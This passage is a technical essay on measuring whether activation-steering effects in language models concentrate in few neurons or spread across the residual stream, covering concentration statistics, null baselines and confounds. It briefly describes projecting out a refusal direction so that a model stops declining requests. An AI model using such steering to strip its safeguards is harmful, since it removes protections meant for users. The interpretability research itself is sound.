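# Whether steering effects concentrate in a few neurons or spread across the residual stream: measurement and confounds

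## Steering vectors, residual dimensions and neurons

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to its internal activations, or removes the part of those activations that lies along the vector. The text then shifts towards a topic or a mood, or away from refusing requests. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, by subtracting its activations on a blank prompt from its activations on the word "weddings". When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

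A steering vector for GPT-2-XL has 1,600 coordinates, and the layers after the point of injection contain many more units. The change in behaviour might depend on a handful of these or on thousands. Researchers have reported both, and part of the disagreement is about what to count.

### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, since at any depth it is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.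 A residual dimension is one coordinate of this vector. Small models have hundreds of these dimensions, and large ones can have tens of thousands.

Each layer has two blocks, attention and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network). With $x^{l}$ for the stream after layer $l$,

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}.$$

Attention moves information between positions. At position $i$, each attention head adds $\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$, a weighted average of the streams at this position and earlier ones, multiplied by the head's own matrix $W_{OV}$.

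The MLP works on one position at a time, and it is where the neurons are. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u\,w^{\mathrm{out}}_u,\qquad n_u=g(x\cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_u).$$

Neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to get its activation, $n_u$. (ReLU, a common choice for $g$, replaces negative numbers with zero.) It then adds $n_u$ times a fixed vector, its output direction $w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$, to the stream. After training, this direction is the same for every input, and only $n_u$ varies. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The comparison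 is apt because, at every token, each active neuron does roughly what an experimenter does when adding a steering vector by hand.

Many recent models, including Llama 3, have gated neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) summarise their structure as gate times up, because the activation is the product of two values computed from the residual stream, $n_u = g(x\cdot w^{\mathrm{gate}}_u)\,(x\cdot w^{\mathrm{up}}_u)$. This activation can be large and negative, in which case the neuron adds the negative of its output direction to the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" when its activation is negative, both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

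Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Adding a large steering vector to the stream therefore shrinks everything else the block reads.

### Two ways to steer, and one way to build the vector

Steering by addition replaces the stream $x$ at a chosen layer with

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering by projection removes whatever component the stream already has along a direction $r$ of length 1:

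$$x \leftarrow x - (x\cdot r)\,r.$$

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) adds a refusal direction $r$ to make a model decline requests and projects out the same direction to stop it declining. Addition shifts the residual stream by the same vector at every token. Projection removes the stream's component along $r$, so the size of the change depends on the token and is zero where there is no such component. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that setting the component to zero is not guaranteed to leave the model in a meaningful state, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under projection.

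The usual recipe for $v$ is the difference in means. The experimenter collects one set of prompts that shows the behaviour and another that does not, for instance requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. For every prompt the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, then averages within each set and subtracts. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), with $b_j$ for the activations that show the behaviour to elicit and $a_i$ for the others,

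$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i.$$

The wedding vector is the special case with one prompt on each side. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares this single-pair method, which adds the vector at one token position, with Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Researchers usually also select which vector to use. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), they compute a candidate for each layer and position and keep the one that steers best or scores best on some statistic.

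This recipe does not favour vectors with few large coordinates. The average activations for two sets of real prompts will differ at least slightly on nearly every residual dimension, and the resulting vector also includes the effects of any other differences between the sets, such as prompt length or subject matter.

### Residual dimensions and neurons are different units

Some papers call residual dimensions neurons, which can be confusing. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 residual dimensions, which all its layers share. It also has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total, and each neuron belongs to only one layer.

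The deeper difference is that the residual stream can be rotated without changing the function the model computes. If every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it is rotated to match, all the individual coordinates change, but the rotations cancel. Rotating the neurons in the same way generally does change the function, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The neuron axes therefore form a privileged basis, which is a coordinate system that the architecture gives features a reason to line up with. According to Elhage and colleagues, the only vectors in a transformer that have a privileged basis are tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations.

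Trained models depart somewhat from this theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual dimensions in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, the dimensions should have looked alike. Replacing the learned normalisation weights with a single shared weight did not remove the outliers, although those weights were an obvious possible cause because they multiply each dimension separately. Random rotations of a finished model hardly changed its loss, so rounding error was an unlikely cause too. The remaining explanation was the optimiser. Adam, the standard choice, divides each coordinate's update by that coordinate's own gradient scale, so its updates depend on the choice of axes even though the loss does not.

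Caples and Neuhaus (2024, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*) trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with plain gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a bell curve, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero without it. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also depend on the choice of axes, while Muon and Shampoo do not. Adam may not be the whole explanation in large models, though. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) kept Adam but changed the architecture, and massive activations (residual dimensions with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical one) became much smaller.

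*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the residual axes are slightly meaningful. The study matched each residual dimension of one model to its best-correlated counterpart in another, over 627 sentences, and compared 12 pairs of models. The average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. A rotation fitted to maximise the match did far better than the models' own axes, so most of the shared structure does not lie along them. The advantage of the models' own axes over randomly rotated ones was close to zero before training and grew during training.

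*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) shows that a model has little need for any particular axes. In 25 training runs with 13 different fixed rotations built into the residual stream, every model reached the same quality. The two results are broadly compatible, since a model can work in almost any residual coordinate system, while ordinary training leaves a faint preference for the one in which the model stores its weights. The number of large coordinates in a steering vector therefore depends on a coordinate system that is nearly, but not completely, arbitrary.

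### Superposition and SAE features

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether a neuron represents one feature, but does not guarantee that it does. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more than two by letting the directions overlap, which caused some interference. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. If large models do the same, steering along one feature's direction will also affect other features that overlap with it.

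Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the packing. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions, drawn from a dictionary usually much larger than the number of dimensions, with only a few active at once. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature, and the feature activations are $f = g(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$. SAE features are a third unit in which researchers can count a steering effect, but they depend on how the SAE was trained.

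Researchers disagree about whether neurons need such help. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a fully interpretable neuron can still be only one of many that produce an effect.

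### Four questions inside the word "concentrated"

A claim that a steering effect is concentrated may mean that the steering vector itself has a few large coordinates and many small ones. Checking this doesn't require running the model, but the answer changes if the residual stream is rotated.

The question may instead be whether adding the vector changes the activations of few downstream units or many. Answering it requires running the model twice on the same tokens, with and without steering, and comparing the activations. Statistics for how unequally the change is distributed across units apply to this question.

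Measuring activations cannot show whether a few units cause the change in behaviour, because a neuron may change a great deal without affecting the output. The experimenter has to intervene, for example by holding some neurons at their unsteered values while the rest respond. The answer also depends on the choice of unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons than when they counted coordinates of the MLP's output, which is computed from the neurons by one matrix multiplication.

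Finally, a claim may be about location, meaning whether only a few layers, or a few components such as attention heads, carry the effect. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the stream unless something cancels it, so every later layer can respond to it. It can also reach the final prediction directly along the stream, in which case no neuron needs to change. The number of layers that carry the effect doesn't determine the number of neurons, since the effect might involve a thousand neurons in one layer or one neuron in each of twelve layers.

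A small invented network shows how much the answers can differ. It has 1,024 residual dimensions, one MLP layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons, and no normalisation. Each neuron's input weight on each dimension is either +1/32 or −1/32. The steering vector $s$ equals neuron 1's input weights, so it has length 1. Every other neuron's input weights agree in sign with $s$ on exactly half the dimensions, so their dot product with $s$ is zero. Only neuron 1's output direction raises the probability of the word "wedding", and no other part of the model reads the residual stream along $s$.

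Adding $10s$ changes each of the 1,024 residual dimensions by about 0.31, so the vector is as spread out as a vector can be. The input to neuron 1 rises by 10, for example from −2 to 8, which raises its activation from 0 to 8. The other 4,095 neurons do not change. Holding neuron 1 at zero eliminates the steering effect.

Adding 10 to the seventh residual dimension alone shifts every neuron's input by about 0.31 in one direction or the other, because every neuron has a weight of ±1/32 there. If half the neurons were active beforehand, about two thousand activations change. Neuron 1's input starts at −2, so the neuron stays inactive and "wedding" becomes no more likely. If its input had started at 1, it would have been one of about two thousand neurons whose activations changed by the same amount, and the only one that affected the behaviour.

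Rotating the residual coordinates can turn the dense vector $s$, which has 1,024 equal-sized coordinates, into the sparse one, whose only non-zero coordinate is the seventh. If every weight that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated to match, all 4,096 neuron activations and the output stay the same, with or without steering.

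## Measuring how concentrated an activation change is

We can tell from the invented network's weights which neurons a vector will change. Nobody can do this with a trained model, so an experimenter compares a steered run with an unsteered one and summarises the activation changes as a number. Each step involves a choice, and some choices can make the same change look concentrated or spread out.

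### Running the same text twice

The steered and unsteered runs have to process the same tokens. If each run writes its own continuation, the steered model soon picks a different word, and from then on the activations differ partly because the text differs. If one run has written "bride" and the other "budget", neurons that respond to either word will show a change, as they would if someone had typed those words into the unsteered model.

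The usual remedy is teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a prepared text token by token instead of its own output. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026), on models that take both images and text, records the model's unsteered response, then computes the probability of each token in it under several steering schedules. Each position therefore holds the same token in every condition. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses fixed text to isolate an effect on the model's internal state. Without steering, the model described two meaningless zones over 12 turns and then received a prompt to choose between them. The experimenters compared its preference with and without steering part of the stored conversation. The words were identical, so an average difference had to come from the hidden activations. Subtracting within each pair also removed variation due to the zones' labels, the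 order of the turns and the wording.

The prepared text can come from the unsteered model or the steered one. Unsteered text shows how the vector acts on ordinary input. Steered text is closer to the model's input in normal use, where the wedding-related words it has already generated reinforce the vector's effect. Neither kind of text reproduces this feedback during the measurement, because the text is fixed and the model's predictions are not added to it.

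Some studies still measure activation changes during free generation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks the size of the change in steered responses, using only the first 50 tokens because the responses differ in length. When steering towards compassion, one method lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. The cutoff makes the lengths equal, but the responses still contain different words.

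An earlier method made the text itself the object of measurement. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, let Gemma-2-2B write 896 continuations of 32 tokens for each steering vector. They fed the finished texts back through the model up to layer 12, and used an SAE with 16,384 features to compare them with unsteered texts. The result was a list of average feature changes,

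$$y=\mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)].$$

They collected such lists for 50,000 vectors and trained a linear predictor on them, then used it to design vectors that raise one chosen feature with few side effects. Across nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.36 on a combined score for behaviour and coherence, compared with 0.22 for difference-in-means vectors. As a measure of concentration, however, the list describes what the steered model wrote rather than how its later layers responded to the vector.

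One of their examples also shows how a common feature can dominate. Steering with a feature that responds to months made the model write years, and most of the ten largest changes were in features for digits. The largest change, 4.58 compared with 1.38 for the next, was in a feature that has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. It accounts for about 72% of the squared change among the ten. A top-1 share computed on that list would make the change look highly concentrated, but the top feature has no obvious connection with years.

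A quicker approach skips the runs and passes the steering vector through an SAE. But an SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so the features of $v$ are not the difference between the features of $x+\alpha v$ and those of $x$. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes mixed results from earlier attempts. In GPT-2 XL, some features matched the steered behaviour and others did not, and removing the seemingly irrelevant ones sometimes improved steering.

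With the text held fixed, the experimenter records each neuron's activation, or each residual dimension's value, in the layers after the injection point for both a steered and an unsteered run. Layers before that point cannot change, so including them only adds zeros. A third run with the steering code on but the strength set to zero is an easy check, because its values should all match those of the unsteered run. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also includes a zero-strength run, to detect drift between the software that produced the original responses and the software used for steering.

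### From thousands of changes to one number

Write $\Delta_{ut}$ for the activation change of unit $u$ at token $t$. Averaging the squared changes over $T$ tokens and dividing by the total over all units gives each unit's share:

$$e_u=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Delta_{ut}^2,\qquad p_u=\frac{e_u}{\sum_w e_w}.$$

The top-k share is the sum of the $k$ largest $p_u$. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of $k$ and doesn't reflect how the rest of the change is distributed.

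The effective number of units, also known as the participation ratio, doesn't need a $k$:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_u e_u\right)^2}{\sum_u e_u^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_u p_u^2}.$$

If $K$ units change equally and the others don't change, this equals $K$, and so does $\exp(H)$, where $H=-\sum_u p_u\ln p_u$ is the entropy.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, measures inequality instead. With the $N$ shares sorted from smallest to largest,

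$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}.$$

It is 0 when all units change equally and $1-1/N$ when one unit accounts for everything.

If eight units change by (6, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) at a single token, the squared changes are 36, 9, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 48. The top unit accounts for 36/48, or 75%, of the squared change. The effective number is 48² divided by the sum of the fourth powers, 2,304/1,380, or about 1.7. In the Gini formula, the weighted sum is 42/384, so $G$ is about 0.78. If the shares are computed from absolute changes, which add up to 12, every statistic shows less concentration.

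| Statistic | Squared change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 75% | 50% |
| Top-2 share | 94% | 75% |
| Effective number of units | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.78 | 0.625 |

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the effective number never exceeds the exponential of the entropy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that entropy is more sensitive to the tail of a distribution. Both papers concern eigenvalues, but the algebra behind the inequality holds for any set of shares. The gap between the two measures can be very large. Suppose one neuron changes by 31.6 and a thousand others change by 1 each, so that the one neuron holds half of the squared change and the thousand together hold the other half. The effective number is 4.0 and the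 exponential of the entropy is 63. It takes 801 units to reach 90% of the squared change, so an effective number of 4 does not mean that four units hold nearly all of it.

Researchers who want a single best statistic sometimes choose the Gini coefficient because of *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, in which Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria. For example, moving some of the change from a large unit to a small one should make a vector less sparse, and rescaling the vector should make no difference. Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. The reciprocal of the effective number of units, which they also tested, did not.

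Two of the criteria are less desirable when the question is whether few or many units change. One requires that duplicating every unit leave the sparsity the same. The Gini coefficient meets this criterion, but the effective number doubles, as a count should. The other requires that adding units with zero change increase the sparsity. Adding eight such units to the example raises the Gini coefficient from 0.78 to 0.89, while the effective number stays at 1.7. A layer with many neurons that never respond can therefore have a high Gini coefficient even if the change is widely shared. If 400 of 4,096 neurons change by equal amounts and the rest do not, the coefficient is 0.90. The Gini coefficient measures the proportion of units that change more than their number, so a paper that reports it should also report an effective number or a top-k share.

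The name "participation ratio" also refers to different formulas in different papers. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) uses it for the squared sum of absolute values divided by the sum of squares, which gives 3 for the eight units rather than 1.7. In *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), the participation ratio has a maximum of $\sqrt{N}$. A perfectly even change across 4,096 units would score 64 by that definition and 4,096 by the one above.

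### Choices that alter the answer

Squaring has a geometric justification because the squared changes add up to the squared length of the whole change. For the residual stream, that total does not depend on the choice of axes, although the shares do. But later layers take weighted sums of unsquared activations, so many small changes can combine into a large effect if the weights line up with them. In the example with 1,001 neurons, the top neuron accounts for 50% of the squared change but only 3% of the absolute change. Squared shares are a reasonable default, but absolute shares are worth reporting too whenever there is a long tail of small changes.

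A neuron's contribution to the residual stream depends on the length of its output direction as well as on its activation. In a gated neuron the split between the two is arbitrary, because doubling the "up" weights and halving the output direction doubles the recorded activation change without changing the model's function. Multiplying each change by $\lVert w^{\text{out}}_u\rVert$ removes this arbitrariness. If the output direction had length 0.5 for the top neuron of the eight and length 1 for the others, the top neuron's weighted change would be 3 instead of 6. Its share of the squared change would fall from 75% to 43%, and the effective number would rise from 1.7 to 2.7.

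Even with this correction, the statistic counts both changes when two neurons with opposite output directions change a lot, though they can cancel each other out. The length of an output direction also doesn't indicate whether any later component reads it. Some researchers instead divide each change by how much the unit normally varies, which measures how unusual the change is for that unit rather than how much it adds to the residual stream.

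The order of averaging can produce a bigger discrepancy. Suppose a vector changes only neuron A on one prompt and only neuron B on another, by equal amounts. Computing the effective number for each prompt and then averaging gives 1, while averaging the squared changes first and then computing it gives 2. With a hundred prompts that each involve a different neuron, the two procedures give 1 and 100. The per-prompt figure is the number of neurons that respond on a typical prompt, and the pooled figure is the number that respond across the whole behaviour. A refusal vector might well act through different neurons for questions about weapons and questions about fraud. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports per-item and pooled versions of its measure separately, because neither can be calculated from the other. The same choice arises within a prompt, where each token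 can have its own small set of neurons.

Another variant averages the signed changes over tokens before squaring. A neuron that rises by 2 on half the tokens and falls by 2 on the other half has an average change of zero but an average squared change of 4. The signed average therefore keeps only the part of the response that is consistent across tokens. The same is true of the feature lists that Chalnev and colleagues compiled, and of any comparison of two means.

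An experimenter can also pool layers or analyze them separately. If one neuron in each of twelve layers changes by the same amount, the effective number is 1 in every layer and 12 overall. If one of those neurons changes ten times as much as each of the others, the pooled number drops to 1.2, although every layer still has one responding neuron. Activations often differ in size between layers, so a pooled statistic may mostly describe the layer with the largest values. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the size of an intervention as $\rho=\lVert h'-h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, the change relative to the original activation. The same steering strength produced very different values of $\rho$ across layers and models, and the strongest interventions had particularly large values in later layers. Scaling each layer's total change to 1 prevents one layer from dominating, but then a layer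 that barely responds counts as much as one that responds strongly. Reporting the statistic separately for each layer avoids the problem.

The last choice applies only to the residual stream. Blocks add to the stream without erasing it, so the change after a later layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta x^{\ell}=\alpha v+\sum_{j}\left(\Delta\mathrm{Attn}^{j}+\Delta\mathrm{MLP}^{j}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the layers from the injection point to $\ell$. The first term is simply what the experimenter put in. If $v$ is dense and the blocks respond weakly, the change will look spread out whatever the model does. In the invented network, the vector $10s$ alone gives 1,024 effective residual dimensions, although exactly one neuron responds to it. Subtracting $\alpha v$ from the reading leaves the model's own response. When the experimenter steers by projection, the amount to take out differs from token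 to token, so the experimenter has to record it.

Later layers may still depend on the steering vector even when it is subtracted for this measurement. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) removed the vector during the run itself. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In two models and four tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when they waited until late layers, where other vectors of the same length also began to change the answer. Later layers evidently kept relying on the vector itself, instead of quickly turning it into a change that would last without it. These vectors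 were very large, however, and smaller ones might behave differently. In the two settings studied most closely, they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations with and without a correct demonstration of the task.

Measuring the change both with and without $\alpha v$ is informative, because the full change is what later layers receive, and subtracting $\alpha v$ leaves what the intervening layers added in response.

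### How the change travels

Two recent studies followed a steering vector's effect through later layers, but neither counted units. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train one vector added at one layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the Qwen model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 14% to between 35% and 40% for most layers, compared with 44% after training all the weights.

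Since most layers worked about equally well, an early vector might simply turn into the later layers' vectors as it travels. To find out, the researchers steered at layer $i$ and computed the change in the residual stream at each later layer $\ell$ on the same input $x$:

$$\Delta F_{\ell,i}(x)=F_{\ell}(x;s_i)-F_{\ell}(x).$$

They then compared each token's change with the vector trained at layer $\ell$, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Qwen model, the change from the layer-14 vector had a similarity of 0.53 to the layer-15 vector, 0.23 to the layer-17 vector and 0.11 to the layer-20 vector. In Llama, the similarity was 0.29 after one layer and 0.15 after three. The early vector does not turn into the later ones, although 0.11 is several times the typical similarity between two random directions in a space of this size.

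The changes still shared some direction across tokens. A second measure compared each token's change with the average change over the dataset. For the Qwen model's layer-0 vector, this similarity was 0.96 at the next layer, fell gradually to 0.31 at layer 25 and recovered to 0.57 at the last layer. In Llama, it was lowest in the middle of the network, at 0.24 in layer 11. Some of this similarity probably comes from the injected vector itself. Every token's change includes the same $s_i$ until later layers cancel it, so the changes would partly align even if the model's responses to different tokens were unrelated.

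At the end of the Qwen model, the average changes from different injection layers had similarities of at least 0.75 among all layers except the last. So a vector's direction at the injection point doesn't reliably predict its direction downstream, and vectors injected at quite different layers can have similar effects on the output. These comparisons don't determine how many units are involved, because a change can rotate substantially within a few coordinates or keep its direction while covering thousands.

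A vector added after the last MLP can only affect the output directly because no neurons come after it, so a neuron-based measurement would record zero change. In the Qwen model, such a vector still more than doubled accuracy and closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models. It mainly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer, and adding that word to the prompt by hand recovered about three quarters of the gain.

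When added one layer earlier, the vector could act through the final block. Sinii and colleagues compared adding it before the block with adding it between the block's attention and MLP. Bypassing attention kept over half of the gain in the Qwen model and about 70% in Llama. This points to the final MLP and a direct effect on the output, but they did not test how many of the MLP's neurons were responsible.

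The other study used SAE features as its units. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, built vectors that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ask one of seven kinds of question, for instance about a proposal's causes or how to implement it. In a teacher-forced experiment, Morise applied the vector to a single token at layer 16, then used SAEs at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 to record which features were active across 200 texts and four positions. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between how often each feature was active in this experiment and how often it is active on questions of the desired kind. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

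At every layer, the divergence followed a roughly parabolic curve as the steering strength varied. The features first moved closer to those of the desired questions and then overshot, and the best strength was similar across layers. The pulse at layer 16 thus had an orderly effect on features as far as layer 31. Part of that effect may again be the injected vector, which these SAEs encode along with the rest of the residual stream. The divergence also sums contributions from all features, so a few large shifts and many small ones can give the same value. Each layer had its own SAE with its own features, so Morise advises against comparing absolute values between layers.

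Morise also looked for an effect on the next token and found little at layer 16 beyond what the design itself produced, since each reading covered four tokens, including the altered one. With forced text, layer 16 could not have shown anything more. Morise added the vector after layer 16 had processed the first token, so when the model processed the next token, its layers up to 16 could attend only to values the vector had not changed. An effect carried by attention would first appear in layer 17, and Morise gives next-token results only for layer 16. If experimenters steer every token, a change at any later layer will probably include contributions from earlier tokens.

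An activation change does not always persist through later layers. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a noisy draft. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers or regressors that read a quantity from the activations, to estimate how far the refinement had progressed. They then steered that estimate at layer 6. By the final blocks, the probes gave nearly the same readings as in the unsteered model, except when the steering target was extreme. The probes track only one quantity, so other parts of the change may have persisted. Even so, a concentration statistic computed just after the injection point could describe a change that has mostly disappeared by the time the model produces its output.

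The number of directions a change occupies can also differ from the number of components that respond to it. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track the state of a small system while reading a list of moves, and then edited the stored state. They tested two systems with slightly different rules. Getting the full effect required changing only one direction of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream for the first system and two for the second. But cutting one attention connection removed 94% of the effect in the first system, while in the second no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting a group of four connections removed 69%.

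## What an unconcentrated change looks like

In a vector of 4,096 random numbers, the largest tenth of the coordinates holds 44% of the squared length, and the effective number of residual dimensions is 1,365. These figures suggest some concentration because some random numbers are larger than others, and squaring exaggerates the difference. A steering vector with the same figures is no more concentrated than random numbers by these measures. A concentration statistic therefore needs a null baseline, which is the value it takes when nothing specific to the steered behaviour is present.

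### Independent Gaussian coordinates

The simplest null is a vector of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Its direction is uniformly random, as is the direction of any fixed vector after a random rotation of the coordinates. The null therefore describes a steering vector with no special relationship to the residual axes.

Let $\varphi(t)$ be the height of the bell curve at $t$, and $Q(t)$ the probability that a draw exceeds $t$. Keeping only the coordinates whose absolute value is above a cutoff $t$ retains a fraction $2Q(t)$ of them, since both tails count. Integration by parts gives their share of the squared length:

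$$2\int_t^\infty z^2\varphi(z)\,dz = 2\,[\,t\,\varphi(t)+Q(t)\,].$$

For example, a cutoff of t = 1.645 keeps 10% of the coordinates. The normal curve's height there is 0.103, so these coordinates account for 2(1.645 × 0.103 + 0.05), or 44%, of the sum of squares. They account for $e^{-t^2/2}$, or 26%, of the sum of absolute values.

| Largest coordinates kept | Share of squared length | Share of absolute values |
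|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 28% | 15% |
| 10% | 44% | 26% |
| 12% | 49% | 30% |
| 20% | 65% | 44% |
| 30% | 78% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% | 80% |
| 55% | 95% | 84% |

A finding that the largest half of a vector's coordinates hold 95% of its squared length is therefore no evidence of concentration. In a random vector they hold 93%, and slightly heavier tails would account for the difference. With coordinates drawn from a Laplace distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, they hold 97%. The table also matters for experiments in which a steering vector still works after its smaller coordinates are deleted. The cosine similarity between the truncated vector and the original is the square root of the share of squared length kept, so a random vector that loses the smaller half of its coordinates still has a similarity of 0.96 to the original.

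For a random Gaussian vector, the average fourth power of a standardized coordinate is 3, so the effective number is $d^2/(3d)=d/3$, or 1,365 for 4,096 dimensions. The exponential of the entropy is about $0.48d$. The Gini coefficient is $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$ for absolute values and $2/\pi\approx0.64$ for squares. In a space this large, the effective number varies little across random vectors, with a standard deviation of about 35. A vector with an effective number of 1,200 would therefore be well outside the usual range, yet only slightly more concentrated than a random one. The vector $s$ from the invented network is less concentrated than a random vector, with an effective number of 1,024 compared with about 341 for a random vector in the same space.

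Averaging over tokens changes the baseline. If the changes at $T$ tokens were independent, averaging the squared changes before computing the shares would give an effective number of

$$N_{\text{eff}}=d\,\frac{T}{T+2}.$$

An unconcentrated change has an effective number of $d/3$ for one token, but $0.83d$ for ten pooled tokens and $0.98d$ for a hundred, because large and small draws average out. Real changes at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the right value for comparison lies between $d/3$ and $d$. An experimenter who pools a hundred tokens, finds an effective number of $d/2$ and compares it with $d/3$ could conclude that the change is unusually spread out when it is concentrated.

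### Neurons are sparse before anyone steers

The Gaussian null is a reasonable starting point for residual dimensions, except the few with extreme values, but it is too weak for neurons. In a layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons with a tenth active on a given token, adding a small random vector to the residual stream shifts every neuron's input, but the inactive neurons stay at zero unless the shift takes them past the threshold. About 410 activations change, and the effective number is about 137, a third of 410. The top 1% of the neurons hold 44% of the squared change, instead of the 8% expected under the Gaussian null. This change is highly concentrated by the standards of the Gaussian table, although the vector is unrelated to any behaviour.

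Gating makes the changes more uneven. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two values, so shifting one changes the activation in proportion to the other. A small push therefore tends to have the largest effect on neurons that are already strongly active.

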